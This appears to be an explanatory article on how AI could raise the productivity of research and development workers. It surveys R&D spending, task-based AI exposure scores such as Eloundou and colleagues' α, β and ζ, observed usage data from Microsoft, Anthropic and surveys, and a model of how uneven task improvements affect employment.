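# How AI could raise the productivity of research and development jobs, and what that means for technological progress

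## What research jobs are and how their work becomes economic growth

Research and development is organised work to create new knowledge, or to turn knowledge into new products and processes. The people who do it include laboratory scientists, engineers, software developers and technicians. They are a small part of the workforce, but the rest of the economy grows richer largely by adopting what they come up with. Economists are therefore particularly interested in how artificial intelligence (AI) affects these jobs. A tool that makes researchers faster might change how quickly technology improves, rather than just lowering the cost of one service, as a tool for accountants would.

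Official statistics divide R&D into three types by aim. Basic research seeks knowledge with no particular use in mind, and applied research seeks knowledge for a practical purpose. Experimental development uses existing knowledge to make new products and processes or to improve old ones. Of the $937 billion the United States spent on R&D in 2023, $625 billion went to development, $174 billion to applied research and $138 billion to basic research, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *U.S. R&D Totaled $937 Billion in 2023* (2026).

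### Who does the work

Job titles are a poor guide to who does research. Many software developers keep existing systems running, while some laboratory technicians and product designers work entirely on new things. The OECD (2026), an organisation of mostly rich countries, therefore counts people both by occupation and by whether they work on research and development. Science, engineering and computing professionals hold about 7% of jobs in its member countries, while people who work on research and development, whatever their occupation, make up almost 1.6% of employment. Researchers, a narrower category that includes engineers and the managers who plan projects, made up 1.1% of employment in the average member country in 2024, up from 0.8% in 2015. The other research and development workers are technicians and support staff.

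The gap between 7% and 1.6% matters because studies of how AI affects "scientists" or "technologists" usually define these groups by occupation, so they include many people who produce no new technology.

Most research in the United States happens inside companies, and the typical American research worker looks more like a company developer or engineer than a professor. In the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Business Enterprise Research and Development Survey aggregate estimates, by questionnaire reference*, which covers 2023, companies reported 2.13 million US research employees: 1.44 million researchers, 0.50 million technicians and 0.19 million support staff. Only about one in ten of the researchers had a PhD. Software accounted for roughly 45% of the research that companies both paid for and carried out themselves in the United States, though the agency had to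 estimate more than half of that software figure statistically because so many firms left the question blank.

### The steps of a research project

Economists who study automation treat an occupation as a bundle of tasks, such as "analyse survey data". The US Department of Labor lists the tasks of each occupation in a public database, O*NET. Economists divide jobs this way because a new technology rarely does a whole job. It may do some tasks in place of the person (automation), help the person do some better or faster (augmentation), and leave others unchanged.

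Benjamin Jones, an economist at Northwestern University, treats a research project the same way in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025). In science, the steps are roughly choosing a question, forming an idea that might answer it, designing a test, collecting and analysing the data, and writing up the result. In product development, they are closer to designing, prototyping and testing.

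Research tasks vary greatly from field to field. An economist who wants to use confidential US census records has to propose the project and win approval for it, get access to a secure data centre, learn how the databases fit together, write the statistical code, check the results repeatedly, and get them cleared for release. Someone designing a cancer drug identifies a mutation that drives the disease, works out the structure and function of the protein involved, finds a compound that disrupts the process with tolerable side effects, and then tests it in cells, in animals and in people. The economist has to wait for approval but does nearly all of the work at a computer, while the drug designer also has to run physical experiments.

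Researchers also return to earlier steps during a project. Jones (2026), in *AI in Research & Development*, a talk for the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, described his own projects as a good deal of trial and error. He settles on a dataset, discovers that it lacks the measurement he needs, and looks for another. Once he has a finding, he spends some time looking for flaws in it before he writes it up. A project can therefore repeat a task several times, whether AI makes that task quick or leaves it slow.

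### What research costs, and who gets the money

The US spent 3.4% of its gross domestic product (GDP) on research and development in 2024, compared with 2.7% in China and 2.1% in the European Union, according to the National Science Board's *The State of U.S. Science and Engineering 2026*. Adjusted for price differences, China's total was slightly larger, at $1.03 trillion compared with $1.01 trillion for the US. Businesses performed 77% of US research and development and paid for 75% of it. Federal funding fell from a peak of 1.86% of GDP in 1964 to 0.63% in 2024, while business funding rose from under 1% in the 1960s to 2.54%, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics.

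Most research spending goes to paying people. Companies spent $681 billion of their own funds on research in the United States in 2023. Of that, 66% went to labour: $339 billion to salaries and benefits, $83 billion to stock-based pay, and $28 billion to temporary staff and contractors. Jones also puts labour's share at around two thirds, using earlier US and international data.

That share depends on which costs count as labour. Without stock awards and temporary staff, it drops to a half. It would be higher if it included the pay of contractors' employees, who presumably received a good part of the $37 billion the companies spent on contract research. For research that companies did with outside funding, much of it clinical trials and defence work, labour's share was nearer 55%. Two thirds is a reasonable round number for business research as a whole, but it is less reliable for any one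 field.

The remaining third covers much more than computers. Companies spent $37 billion on materials and supplies, and $46 billion on equipment, leased facilities and depreciation. Jones points out that AI has no obvious way to replace much of this. For example, a laboratory with better software still needs reagents and a building.

### Why an idea is worth more than its cost

Research accounts for 3.4% of GDP. If it were an ordinary industry, using AI to make everyone in it 20% more productive would raise national output once, by about 0.7%, and there would be little reason to single it out.

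Research differs from other work because it produces ideas, which any number of people can use at once. A combine harvester can work only one field at a time, but every farm in the world can use its design simultaneously without leaving less for the others. Economists call such goods non-rival. The value of an idea grows with the number of people who use it, while the cost of finding it stays the same. A method that saves each user one hour a year saves a hundred hours a year in a firm of a hundred people and a hundred million in a workforce of a hundred million.

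A patent lets its owner stop others from using an invention for a limited period, but in return the owner has to make the invention public, and other inventors read about it. The National Science Board calls the resulting benefits to others spillovers, and looks for evidence of them in the citations in patents. US patents granted in 2024 cited scientific articles about 642,000 times, and 56% of those citations were to foreign authors. Although a citation does not prove that the inventor needed the article, these figures suggest that little of the knowledge behind an invention has to come from the inventor's own firm, or even country.

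Jones calculates that US income per person, after inflation, is now 18 to 20 times its 1870 level, which is equivalent to steady growth of about 2% a year. Life expectancy at birth has also risen by about 35 years. These gains came from new ways of doing things, not from doing more of what people did in 1870. For example, the journey from Illinois to California took five or six months by covered wagon in the mid-nineteenth century and now takes under five hours by jet.

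The usual statistical proxy for this kind of progress is total factor productivity, which is output divided by a combined measure of the labour and capital used to produce it. If a factory makes 5% more with the same staff, hours and machines, its total factor productivity has risen by 5%. Between 2017 and 2024, total factor productivity rose by 8% across US businesses outside farming and by 13% in the information sector, which includes software publishing. But it also rises when management improves or when fewer machines stand idle in a busy year, and it doesn't count the extra 35 years of life.

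### The kinds of AI involved

A specialised AI tool is trained for one kind of problem. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, for example, predicts the shapes of proteins, and work on it earned a Nobel Prize in 2024. GNoME, from the same company, generates designs for new materials that should be stable.

General-purpose AI means large language models and the agents that developers build on them. A large language model is a program whose many internal values have been adjusted to fit an enormous body of text, so that it can continue a piece of writing one word at a time. Further training gets it to follow instructions. The same model can then draft a literature review, write statistical code or, in Jones's example, chat with an economist about quantum mechanics. An agent is a model that can also act. It takes a goal, gathers information as it works, decides on a next step and carries it out. *The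 Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI*, by Baily, Byrne and colleagues, mentions Claude Code, from the AI company Anthropic. Programmers give it a whole task, such as tracking down a bug, and it reads and changes the files itself.

The similar phrase "general-purpose technology" is older and is not specific to AI. It refers to a technology that spreads widely, keeps improving and prompts further inventions, as electricity did. Baily and colleagues also discuss the "invention in the method of invention", which makes research itself cheaper or better. The microscope is an example.

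General-purpose technologies and inventions in the method of invention matter because their benefits last longer than those of an ordinary innovation. An ordinary innovation raises productivity growth only while firms are adopting it. Once everyone has it, output stays higher but growth returns to its earlier rate. A general-purpose technology can keep renewing that growth because the core technology improves and other people build new things on it. An invention in the method of invention has lasting benefits because it also lowers the cost of later discoveries. Baily and colleagues find suggestive evidence that generative AI, which includes large language models, is both. They also note that the gains can take decades to arrive. The foundations of modern computing were in place by the end of the 1940s, but the productivity surge that economists credit to information technology came about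 fifty years later.

### Two routes from AI to higher output

AI can raise output by making existing goods and services cheaper to produce, so that each insurance claim, legal contract or web page takes fewer hours of work. It can also help researchers, engineers and developers produce new technology faster, which raises everyone else's output as the technology spreads. The same software may well do both. A coding agent cuts the cost of existing production when it maintains a bank's website, and it speeds up the development of new technology when it helps build a new simulation tool for chemists.

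Ordinary production is about 97% of the economy, so improving it directly affects far more output than improving research does. But the gains from research could eventually be larger because growth compounds. In a hypothetical example, AI cuts production costs enough to raise US output by 5% once, and growth then continues at 2% a year. In an alternative case, AI does nothing for existing production but raises annual growth from 2% to 2.5%. Output is higher in the first case until year ten, when both economies are about 5% above where they would have been without AI. The faster-growing economy is 16% above that path after thirty years and 28% above it after fifty, while the other is still 5% above it.

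This is roughly why Jones suggests that a change in the rate of growth could be AI's most important economic effect. But the example assumes that the extra half a percentage point lasts. If each discovery makes the next one harder to find, some of the boost will fade. The example also assumes that the whole project moves faster when researchers work faster, which depends on the tasks AI has not sped up. A team that finds its cancer compound in an afternoon still has to test it in cells, in animals and in people.

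## How exposure to AI is scored, and why research and technology jobs rank highest

When economists first tried to identify which jobs large language models could speed up, few people had used the models at work, so they had little evidence on productivity. Instead, they took lists of the tasks in each job and judged whether AI could help with each one. A job's exposure is the share of its tasks that AI could make much faster at the same quality.

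The most cited scores come from *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023), a working paper that *Science* published in revised form in 2024. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and the fourth, Daniel Rock, is an economist at the University of Pennsylvania. The title is a pun on "generative pre-trained transformer", the kind of model behind ChatGPT, and "general-purpose technology", which economists also abbreviate as GPT.

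### How the raters scored each task

Eloundou and colleagues took 19,265 tasks from the O*NET database. For each task, a rater imagined a worker of average skill with a laptop and OpenAI's most powerful language model, then judged whether the model could at least halve the time the task takes without lowering the quality. Quality counted as equal if the person receiving the work would not notice or care that a model had helped.

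Each task got one of three labels:

- **E0:** the model cannot halve the time, or it makes the work worse.
- **E1:** the model alone, through a chat window, can halve the time.
- **E2:** the model alone cannot halve the time, but software built on top of it could. Such software might read documents longer than 2,000 words, look up recent facts or search a company's files.

A further label covered tasks that needed image tools, but Eloundou and colleagues merged it with E2 in their analysis.

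People and GPT-4 both rated exposure. The human raters were the authors, along with contractors who had experience reviewing output from OpenAI's models. They mostly labelled 2,087 broader work activities, such as "monitor computer system performance", and the authors then applied those labels to the tasks. An early version of GPT-4 labelled every task directly.

The authors then calculated three scores for each occupation, where E1 and E2 stand for the share of its tasks with that label:

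- α = E1
- β = E1 + 0.5 × E2
- ζ = E1 + E2

α counts only the tasks that a chatbot could speed up by itself, while ζ also counts every task that added software could reach. β gives those extra tasks half weight, because somebody has to build the software and fit it into the work before anyone saves time. It always falls exactly halfway between the other two. The half is a convention and not an estimate of anything, and the authors do not all like it equally. Rock told Benzell and Fradkin, two economists who interviewed him for their podcast, that he likes β more than his co-authors do.

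### An invented example

Suppose a researcher at a battery company has a job made up of ten tasks. Under the rules that Eloundou and colleagues gave their raters, the labels might look like this:

| Task | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Write code to analyse test data | E1 | The model can write code |
| Write up results for colleagues | E1 | The model can draft text |
| Comment on a colleague's short draft | E1 | The model can give feedback on a document |
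| Translate a supplier's technical note | E1 | The model can translate |
| Review recent research papers | E2 | Needs software that finds and reads long, recent documents |
| Search the company's past experiments | E2 | Needs access to the company's files |
| Draw diagrams for a presentation | E2 | Needs an image tool |
| Assemble test batteries | E0 | Needs hands |
| Clean and repair test equipment | E0 | Needs hands |
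| Train technicians at the bench | E0 | Needs a person to demonstrate |

Four tasks are E1 and three are E2. The job's α is therefore 40%, its β is 55% (four tasks plus half of three, out of ten) and its ζ is 70%. AI could speed up "over half" of this researcher's tasks only if the added software exists.

The scores reflect how many of a job's tasks are exposed, not how long those tasks take. If all ten tasks took equally long, halving the time on the seven exposed ones would save 35% of the working week. If the three bench tasks took up 60% of the week, it would save only 20%. Eloundou and colleagues found that several ways of weighting tasks, including by O*NET's importance ratings, barely changed the overall results, but those ratings don't measure how long a task takes.

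### Which jobs came out on top

The 2024 version of *GPTs are GPTs* found that only 1.8% of jobs had over half their tasks exposed to a language model alone. The share rose to just over 46% when existing software and software that developers were likely to build were also counted.

The most exposed group was "scientists and researchers", followed by "technologists", which includes software engineers and data scientists, according to the news site Tech Brew. The study was not originally about research. Rock told Benzell and Fradkin that one of the journal's reviewers suggested comparing research tasks with other work. He takes the result as a sign that language models could speed up economic growth, "at least temporarily, hopefully longer term".

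In the working paper, human raters scored some occupations very high. They gave survey researchers an α of 75% and a β of 84%, which implies a ζ of about 94%, and animal scientists an α of 67% and a β of 78%. Thirty-four occupations, including stonemasons and dishwashers, had no exposed tasks on any measure. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and Simon, 2026) averaged the Eloundou scores within broad occupational groups. The averages ranged from 0.07 for construction and extraction to 0.74 for computer and mathematical jobs.

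In GPT-4's ratings, a language model alone could halve the time mathematicians spend on every one of their tasks. The human raters also gave mathematicians a ζ of 100%, but thought many of the tasks would need added software. Mathematicians were not in the human raters' top five on β, so the raters' α for them was at most 56%. According to Rock, his co-author Pamela Mishkin received angry emails from mathematicians who thought the scores were far too high. Rock now uses language models to turn rough verbal arguments into formal economic models, though he has to check the results for mistakes.

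### The scores describe the AI of early 2023

*AI Exposure Scores* (2026), a critique of how researchers use these numbers, points out that they reflect what language models could do in early 2023. The rating instructions described a model that could take in about 2,000 words at a time and knew nothing about the past year except what the user supplied. Rock thinks someone should probably redo the ratings now that there are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

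In *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, Dominski, Boes and Lee (2026) split the O*NET tasks into 99,157 smaller pieces and had three language models rate each piece for four stages of AI: machine learning before chatbots, chatbots, reasoning models and agents. Their score combines the time AI could save, whether it could finish the work without a person, and how much of the work people still do better. On a 100-point scale, the average occupation's score rose from 12 at the first stage to 27, 36 and 45 at the next three.

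These numbers use a different formula, so they can't be compared directly with α or ζ. But they suggest that the gap between what a model can do alone and what it can do with software matters much less than it did. In 2023, an E2 label often meant that a rater could imagine a useful product. Agents can now search the web, read long documents and work through a company's files, so ζ is probably a better guide than α to what is technically possible with current AI.

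### Why research and technology jobs score high

Much of research consists of turning text, code and data into more text, code and data. Nearly all the tasks on the raters' E1 list are of this kind, such as writing and editing text, writing code, translating, summarising, and answering questions about a document. The tasks on the E2 list are much like those involved in a literature review.

Programming is the skill most strongly associated with high exposure. Eloundou and colleagues regressed each occupation's score on O*NET's ratings of how important various skills are to it. With other skills held constant, β was about 62 percentage points higher at the highest importance of programming than at the lowest. For writing, the difference was 47 points. Software developers, data scientists and many engineers use both skills every day.

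Counting added software also greatly raises the exposure scores of highly educated work. For occupations that typically require a doctorate or professional degree, the human raters' scores averaged 21% for α and 60% for ζ. Occupations that require a bachelor's degree scored higher, at 23% and 70%. The bachelor's-level scores matter here because most researchers in American companies do not have a PhD.

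Laboratory and field work scores low mainly because of how the exercise was set up. The imagined worker had a laptop but no other physical tools or materials, and the instructions told raters to mark tasks that need in-person demonstration as E0. One example in the instructions, a quality inspector who cleans or repairs equipment, was E0 because more than half of the work requires hands. A chemist's sample preparation or an ecologist's insect trapping would get the same label, however much AI might help with the rest of the job.

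Another example in the instructions may have raised research scores. The task, for computer scientists, was to "apply theoretical expertise and innovation to create or apply new technology", and it was labeled E1 on the grounds that a model can learn theory during training. That was a generous view of what a chatbot could do in early 2023. Raters who followed this example would have tended to label a lot of conceptual research work as exposed.

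### Why science skills seemed to lower exposure

In the 2023 working paper's regression on skills, science and critical thinking were associated with lower exposure. This seems to contradict the later version, in which scientists ranked highest. The working paper does not explain the result.

The published coefficients may explain why research jobs rank high, although this is an inference and not the paper's own explanation. Each coefficient describes one skill with all the others held constant. For β, the coefficients were −0.23 for science and −0.20 for critical thinking, compared with +0.47 for writing, +0.47 for reading and +0.62 for programming. Research jobs tend to require all five skills, and the coefficient for writing alone is enough to offset those for science and critical thinking combined.

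On this reading, if two jobs need equal amounts of writing, reading and programming, the one that relies more on science is less exposed to AI. That could easily be because that job involves more work in a laboratory or clinic. O*NET defines the science skill as using scientific rules and methods to solve problems, which nurses and technicians do as well as researchers.

So the regression does not show that scientists have low exposure, although some readers have taken it that way. For example, *AI and jobs*, a review of the field by del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025), cites the paper for the view that occupations requiring analytical and scientific skills appear less exposed for now.

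A newer paper, *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (2026), scored occupations in two ways, one based on simulations, and found critical thinking among the skills most strongly correlated with exposure, along with writing, reading and speaking. This fits the explanation above, because jobs that need critical thinking usually need a lot of reading and writing too. But AI had also improved considerably by 2026, and it may have become better at the parts of a job that need critical thinking.

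### What other indices find

Felten, Raj and Seamans measured exposure through the abilities each job requires, rather than through time saved. They paid online workers to judge how closely areas of AI progress, such as image recognition and language modelling, relate to human abilities such as oral comprehension or inductive reasoning. They then used O*NET to work out how much each occupation depends on those abilities. The scores are relative, and *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) explains that the average across 774 occupations is set to zero. A high score therefore means that a job is more exposed than most, and does not correspond to any particular share of its tasks.

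Webb picked out AI patents by keyword, extracted verb-noun pairs such as "diagnose disease" from their titles, and looked for the same pairs in O*NET's task descriptions. This method has the advantage of relying on actual inventions, but companies do not patent everything, and a matching pair of words is weak evidence that an invention can do the task.

*Workers' exposure to AI* (2026), a brief from the International Labour Organization, compares these indices by broad occupational group. Webb's index ranks computer and mathematical jobs among the most exposed and puts architecture and engineering near the top. Felten's and Eloundou's also concentrate exposure in skilled fields such as computing, mathematics and finance. Frey and Osborne's index, from before generative AI, instead puts office support and repair work at the top. It was based on the judgment of experts who expected creative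 and social work to remain out of AI's reach.

The newest index here, which the OECD published in 2026, ranks research jobs lower than the others do. It rates AI in nine areas, including language, problem-solving, social interaction and physical manipulation, and measures how far AI falls short of what each occupation requires. A smaller gap means higher exposure. According to Wealth Professional's *OECD maps AI's biggest job risks but could there be an upside?*, office and administrative jobs have the smallest gap, at 0.8, compared with 5.8 for both teaching and legal jobs. Computer and mathematical jobs and parts of the life sciences would become highly exposed only if AI's cognitive abilities advanced another level.

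The indexes probably disagree because they measure different things. Eloundou and colleagues counted tasks that a worker could do in half the time with AI's help, while the OECD compared AI with everything the job demands. If a model lets a programmer finish most tasks twice as fast but could not do the whole job, programming would score as highly exposed on the first measure and only moderately exposed on the second. Time saved is the more relevant measure for judging whether AI raises researchers' productivity.

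The evidence for high exposure is stronger for technologists than for scientists. In Dominski and colleagues' ratings, computer programmers' scores rose the most of any occupation between the first and last stages of AI, by 65 points, and software developers' scores rose by 57. None of the ten occupations with the largest increases was in laboratory or field science. The claim that scientists rank first rests mainly on the Eloundou scores, and "scientists" covers everyone from mathematicians to people who spend most of the week at a lab bench.

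### How far to trust the scores

Most of the human raters knew a lot about language models but much less about the jobs. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that good labels would have to come from people who do each job or know it in depth. The raters also usually saw a work activity without knowing which occupation it belonged to. For instance, "Execute sales or other financial transactions" covers both a casino cashier who handles cash in person and an online merchant who emails a receipt.

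The opposite worry about GPT-4's ratings is that a model might overrate its own abilities. The average α, which measures what a model can do alone, was about 14% for both people and GPT-4, so it doesn't show this. GPT-4 gave higher ratings than people did when added software was counted, with an average ζ of 55% compared with 46%. Slightly rewording the instructions also lowered GPT-4's average β from 0.33 to 0.26.

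People and GPT-4 agreed only slightly more often than chance about which tasks a model could speed up alone. They gave the same answer for 81% of tasks, but each answered no about 85% of the time, and two raters who did that at random would agree on roughly 75% of tasks. The correlation between their answers was 0.22. When the question was whether a model could help with or without added software, they agreed on 82% of tasks, compared with about 50% expected by chance, and the correlation was 0.65. The 46% figure is therefore more reliable than the 1.8% figure, which depends on the kind of judgement on which the raters agreed least.

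Rankings of occupations seem more reliable than the scores themselves. The three models that Dominski and colleagues used ranked occupations in nearly the same order, with correlations above 0.9, but their scores differed in level. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026), which bases its index on what AI could learn through trial and error, found a similar pattern. Its three rating models all gave a zero to about 43% of tasks, but one scored the remaining tasks noticeably higher than the others did. However, language models are trained on much of the same text, so they could easily share mistakes about, for example, what chemists do.

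The requirement to halve the time is also arbitrary, as Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge. They chose it partly because raters would find it easy to apply. A task that AI shortens by 40% adds nothing to the score, while a cut from ten hours to ten minutes counts the same as a cut from ten hours to five. A research job with an α of 40% could therefore gain a little or a great deal from AI.

A more basic problem is that tasks depend on one another. A researcher can't analyse data before an experiment has produced any, and one slow task can hold up those that follow. Eloundou and colleagues accept that if work can't be accurately described as a list of separate tasks, their analysis "would largely be invalidated". This risk seems greater in research, where people often return to earlier steps.

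Finally, all of these indices start from the tasks people do now, so they can miss technology that makes a task unnecessary. The ILO brief gives the example of typewriter mechanics. Their work would have looked safe from automation because nobody built a robot to repair typewriters, but then computers replaced typewriters. Similarly, the hands-on steps of working out a protein's shape by experiment would get an E0, yet a good prediction from AlphaFold can sometimes replace the experiment. The Eloundou scores miss this kind of gain because they cover only language models and software built on them.

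### Exposure does not mean job loss

The scores put 18.5% of employees in occupations where AI could speed up at least half of the tasks, which does not mean that AI would take over half of anyone's job. Some press reports nevertheless treated the scores as a list of jobs in danger. The German technology site heise online wrote that 18.5% of employees would face an "LLM takeover rate" of 50%, and its headline asked whether scientists, researchers and technologists were "most at risk". Tech Brew described the same groups as "most exposed to risks of future job loss".

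Eloundou and colleagues defined exposure without distinguishing between AI that helps workers and AI that replaces them. According to Tech Brew, they consider it hard to predict which will happen. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026) also notes that the exposure score β "is not a record of workers completing tasks with AI".

Academic writing can also treat exposure as a risk of automation. del Rio-Chanona and colleagues describe software developers as "at a high risk of automation" based on the Eloundou scores, even though they warn elsewhere in the review that there is no agreement on what a high score means for workers. The ILO brief, which some of the same people wrote, says that exposure measures should not be used to forecast job losses. The OECD attaches a similar warning to its index, according to Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities*.

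Rock rejects the idea that exposed workers are necessarily in trouble. "I don't think job losses should be our operating model," he told Knowledge at Wharton, his business school's magazine. He also thinks that whether AI automates or augments work is a weaker guide to workers' prospects than people assume. Someone might be delighted to have AI take over a task they hate. But AI that only assists could let one person do the work of ten, and the other nine might lose their jobs. The outcome depends partly on how much more of the work people want once it becomes cheaper.

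## From exposure to use and employment

The exposure scores are judgements about what AI could do. Microsoft and Anthropic have since examined what people use it for by matching their users' conversations with AI to the tasks and work activities in O*NET.

### Microsoft's applicability score

*Working with AI* (Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) studied about 200,000 conversations that people in the United States had with Bing Copilot, Microsoft's free chatbot, between January and September 2024. A language model matched each conversation to O*NET's list of 332 broad work activities, once for what the user was trying to do and once for what the chatbot did. Someone who asks how to fix a printer, for example, is trying to repair equipment, while the chatbot is explaining a technical procedure.

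The "AI applicability score" of an occupation is a sum over the activities it involves:

score = sum of (importance × completion × scope)

Importance is the activity's weight in the occupation. Completion is the share of conversations in which the chatbot finished the user's task, and scope is the share in which it could help with at least a moderate part of the activity. A language model judged completion and scope. Activities that make up less than 0.05% of Copilot use count as zero. Tomlinson and colleagues calculated one score for user goals and another for chatbot actions, then averaged them.

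| Occupation or group | Score |
|---|---|
| Mathematicians | 0.39 |
| Data scientists | 0.36 |
| Computer occupations | 0.29 |
| Social scientists | 0.26 |
| Engineers | 0.22 |
| Physical scientists | 0.21 |
| Life scientists | 0.20 |
| Science technicians | 0.13 |

Mathematicians score higher than data scientists because Copilot users' conversations covered 91% of mathematicians' activities, weighted by importance, compared with 77% of data scientists' activities. But Copilot finished the task less often in conversations about mathematicians' activities, 74% of the time compared with 86% for data scientists.

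*Microsoft Study* (Buntz, 2025), an article in the trade magazine *Research & Development World*, concluded that chatbots could widen the productivity gap between desk work and bench work. It used medical equipment preparers, who score 0.02, as a stand-in for laboratory staff. Science technicians are a closer match, and they score 0.13, which is well below data scientists but not near zero.

The formula doesn't include users' occupations, so a high score doesn't mean that people in the job use Copilot a lot. The mathematicians' score reflects anyone who wanted help with similar activities. Passenger attendants score 0.38, almost the same as mathematicians, presumably because much of their job is answering questions. The scores depend heavily on the 0.05% cut-off, so they are better for comparing occupations than for estimating how much of a job AI can help with. Still, their correlation with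 the Eloundou ratings is 0.73, which suggests that the raters were broadly right about where language models would be useful.

*AI in the Enterprise* (Counts, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applied nearly the same method to 105,000 conversations from February 2026 with Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, which people use mostly at work. Computer and mathematical jobs scored highest, at 0.64. This score can't be compared directly with the much lower one from 2024, because the product, the users and the model that classified the conversations were all different.

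Among users with job titles in research and data analysis, 34% of requests were for information, 21% for help improving a text, 16% for help with programming and only 5% for analytical reasoning. In software and IT jobs, programming accounted for 20% of requests. These figures probably understate how much technical staff use AI for code, because many of them have separate coding tools. The data also exclude educational institutions, and therefore most academic scientists.

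### Anthropic's observed exposure

In 2026 Anthropic published a measure called "observed exposure", which combines the Eloundou ratings with data on how people use its model, Claude. A task counts as covered if the raters thought a language model could speed it up and people use Claude for it often enough at work. It gets full weight if Claude does it outright, and half weight if Claude only assists. Anthropic then averages the tasks in each occupation, weighting them by the time they take. The original exposure scores were not weighted by time.

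Computer programmers come first, with 75% coverage. Data entry keyers have 67%, and about 30% of workers have none at all.

Coverage is much lower for computer and mathematical jobs as a group. Anthropic calculates that language models could in theory speed up 94% of the tasks in these jobs, but observed exposure is only 33%. Part of the gap comes from how Anthropic built the measure. If programmers used Claude for every task but always worked alongside it, their job would score 50%. The measure also leaves out work done with ChatGPT or Copilot. These workers could therefore be using AI for considerably more than 33% of their tasks.

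### What researchers and developers report

Surveys can count people who use any company's AI, but they rely on what respondents say about themselves. In surveys by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, the share of developers using AI tools rose from 44% in 2023 to 62% in 2024 and 79% in 2025, according to Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026). Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) reports that more than 30,000 people took the 2026 survey, and that 73% of those who used coding assistants or agents did so daily. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) cautions that respondents choose to take part and that the question about AI changed in 2026, so the newest figures aren't exactly comparable with earlier ones.

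Scientists also use AI widely, though estimates vary with the question. The publisher Wiley surveyed more than 2,400 researchers and found that overall AI use rose from 57% in 2024 to 84% in 2025, while use for research and publication tasks rose from 45% to 62%, according to Research Information's *Researchers' AI expectations undergo "significant reality check"*. Another publisher, Elsevier, surveyed 3,200 researchers and found that 58% used AI. Of these, 61% mainly used it to find recent research, and researchers preferred to do the creative work themselves, according to *Elsevier reports* in Cursor, the news site of Eindhoven University of Technology. Corporate researchers, who matter more for total research spending, were somewhat ahead, with about a third not yet using AI for work, according to SelectScience's *New Elsevier survey finds one in three corporate researchers have not yet*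 (2025).

The largest and most recent of these surveys of scientists took place in March 2026 and had 10,480 respondents in 117 countries. *Early-career researchers lead shift towards AI-first discovery in research workflows* (Springer Nature, 2026) reports that about 48% of researchers with under three years' experience frequently used AI to gather information and to improve or edit papers, compared with about 34% of those with at least 20 years' experience. Researchers used AI less for reviewing papers and deciding where to submit them. General-purpose AI accounted for 76% of the tools they mentioned.

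Agents are less common in universities than in software companies. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) reports that 28% of academic researchers used agents at work every day in April 2026, compared with 40% of full-stack developers, who build both the visible part of a website and the systems behind it. The survey had only about 1,100 respondents, so the number of academics was probably small.

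### Why use lags behind potential

Anthropic suggests that some tasks are missing from its data because models are not yet good enough at them, and that others are slow to change because of legal constraints, special software or the need for a person to check the result. For example, the Eloundou raters thought a language model could speed up authorising drug refills, but Anthropic had not seen anyone use Claude for this.

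Reliability seems to be the biggest concern among technical workers. In Stack Overflow's April survey, 47% strongly agreed that accuracy was a barrier to using agents, down from 57% a year earlier. About 63% rarely or never let agents run entirely on their own. Checking everything an agent does can take up much of the time it saves. Wiley's respondents had also lowered their expectations of AI as they gained experience with it, although 85% said it had made them more efficient.

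Confidentiality is the next barrier. In the April survey, 44% strongly agreed that security concerns were a barrier, down from 56%. For an industrial researcher, the most useful material to give a model, such as unpublished test results, may be what the company least wants to send to an outside service.

The share of developers who call cost a barrier to using agents has fallen to 38%, from 53% in 2025. But Springer Nature found that only 11% of researchers had institutional funding for their main AI tool, and that most used free tools or paid for it themselves. This may keep many academics from using the more capable agents, which can be expensive to run.

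Workplace rules seem to be a smaller obstacle, at least in software. Among full-stack developers, 63% disagreed that their company's IT or security policies were a barrier. The evidence on skill is weaker, because these surveys did not test how well people use AI. But developers do limit AI to work they understand. In the 2026 survey, 67% used it to write code in familiar areas, and 20% used it to deploy, operate or fix systems that customers were already using.

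### When AI lowers demand for an occupation

Greater use of AI could either raise or lower the number of research jobs. Liu, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025), in *Technology and Labor Markets*, offer a model of when each should happen. In their model, workers do each task with the help of equipment or software, and new technology makes that equipment or software better or cheaper. The effect on employment in an occupation is roughly:

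change in employment = −a × average improvement + b × concentration + spillovers

The average improvement covers all the job's tasks, weighted by importance. A higher average usually lowers employment because technology replaces some of the labour, but it raises employment if cheaper work increases demand for the occupation's output enough. Concentration is the variance of the improvement across tasks. Higher concentration raises employment because people can move their time to tasks that technology has not improved, where their work is now more valuable. Spillovers include the extra demand for workers when an industry becomes more productive or launches new products.

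Suppose a battery researcher has five equally important tasks: reading papers, writing code, drafting reports, running experiments and planning the next test. An improvement of 1 means AI gets much better at a task, and 0 means no change. This example uses invented values of 10% for a and 20% for b, and assumes no spillovers.

| What AI improves | Average | Concentration | Change in employment |
|---|---|---|---|
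| Coding by 1, nothing else | 0.2 | 0.16 | +1.2% |
| All five tasks by 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | −2% |
| Every task except experiments by 1 | 0.8 | 0.16 | −4.8% |
| All five tasks by 1 | 1 | 0 | −10% |

The first two rows have the same average improvement but opposite effects on employment. If AI takes over most of the coding, the researcher can spend that time on experiments, so each researcher becomes more valuable to the company and employment rises. If AI improves every task a little, the researcher has no particular task to move to, and employment falls.

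The table also shows why a first wave of AI could be good for research jobs and a later one bad for them. As AI spreads to more tasks, the average keeps rising, but concentration peaks when half the tasks have improved and then falls. Spillovers could still reverse the result. For example, if better batteries led companies to hire 6% more researchers, employment in the third row would rise by 1.2%.

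To test the model, Liu and colleagues compared the text of patents going back to the nineteenth century with descriptions of the tasks in each occupation. In most periods, occupations with higher average exposure to new technology later had slower employment growth, though concentrated exposure partly offset this. The exception was 1880–1920, when the census also changed how it defined occupations. The researchers also used breakthroughs in other fields of technology to predict which inventions would follow, which made the results less likely to reflect inventors responding to labour shortages.

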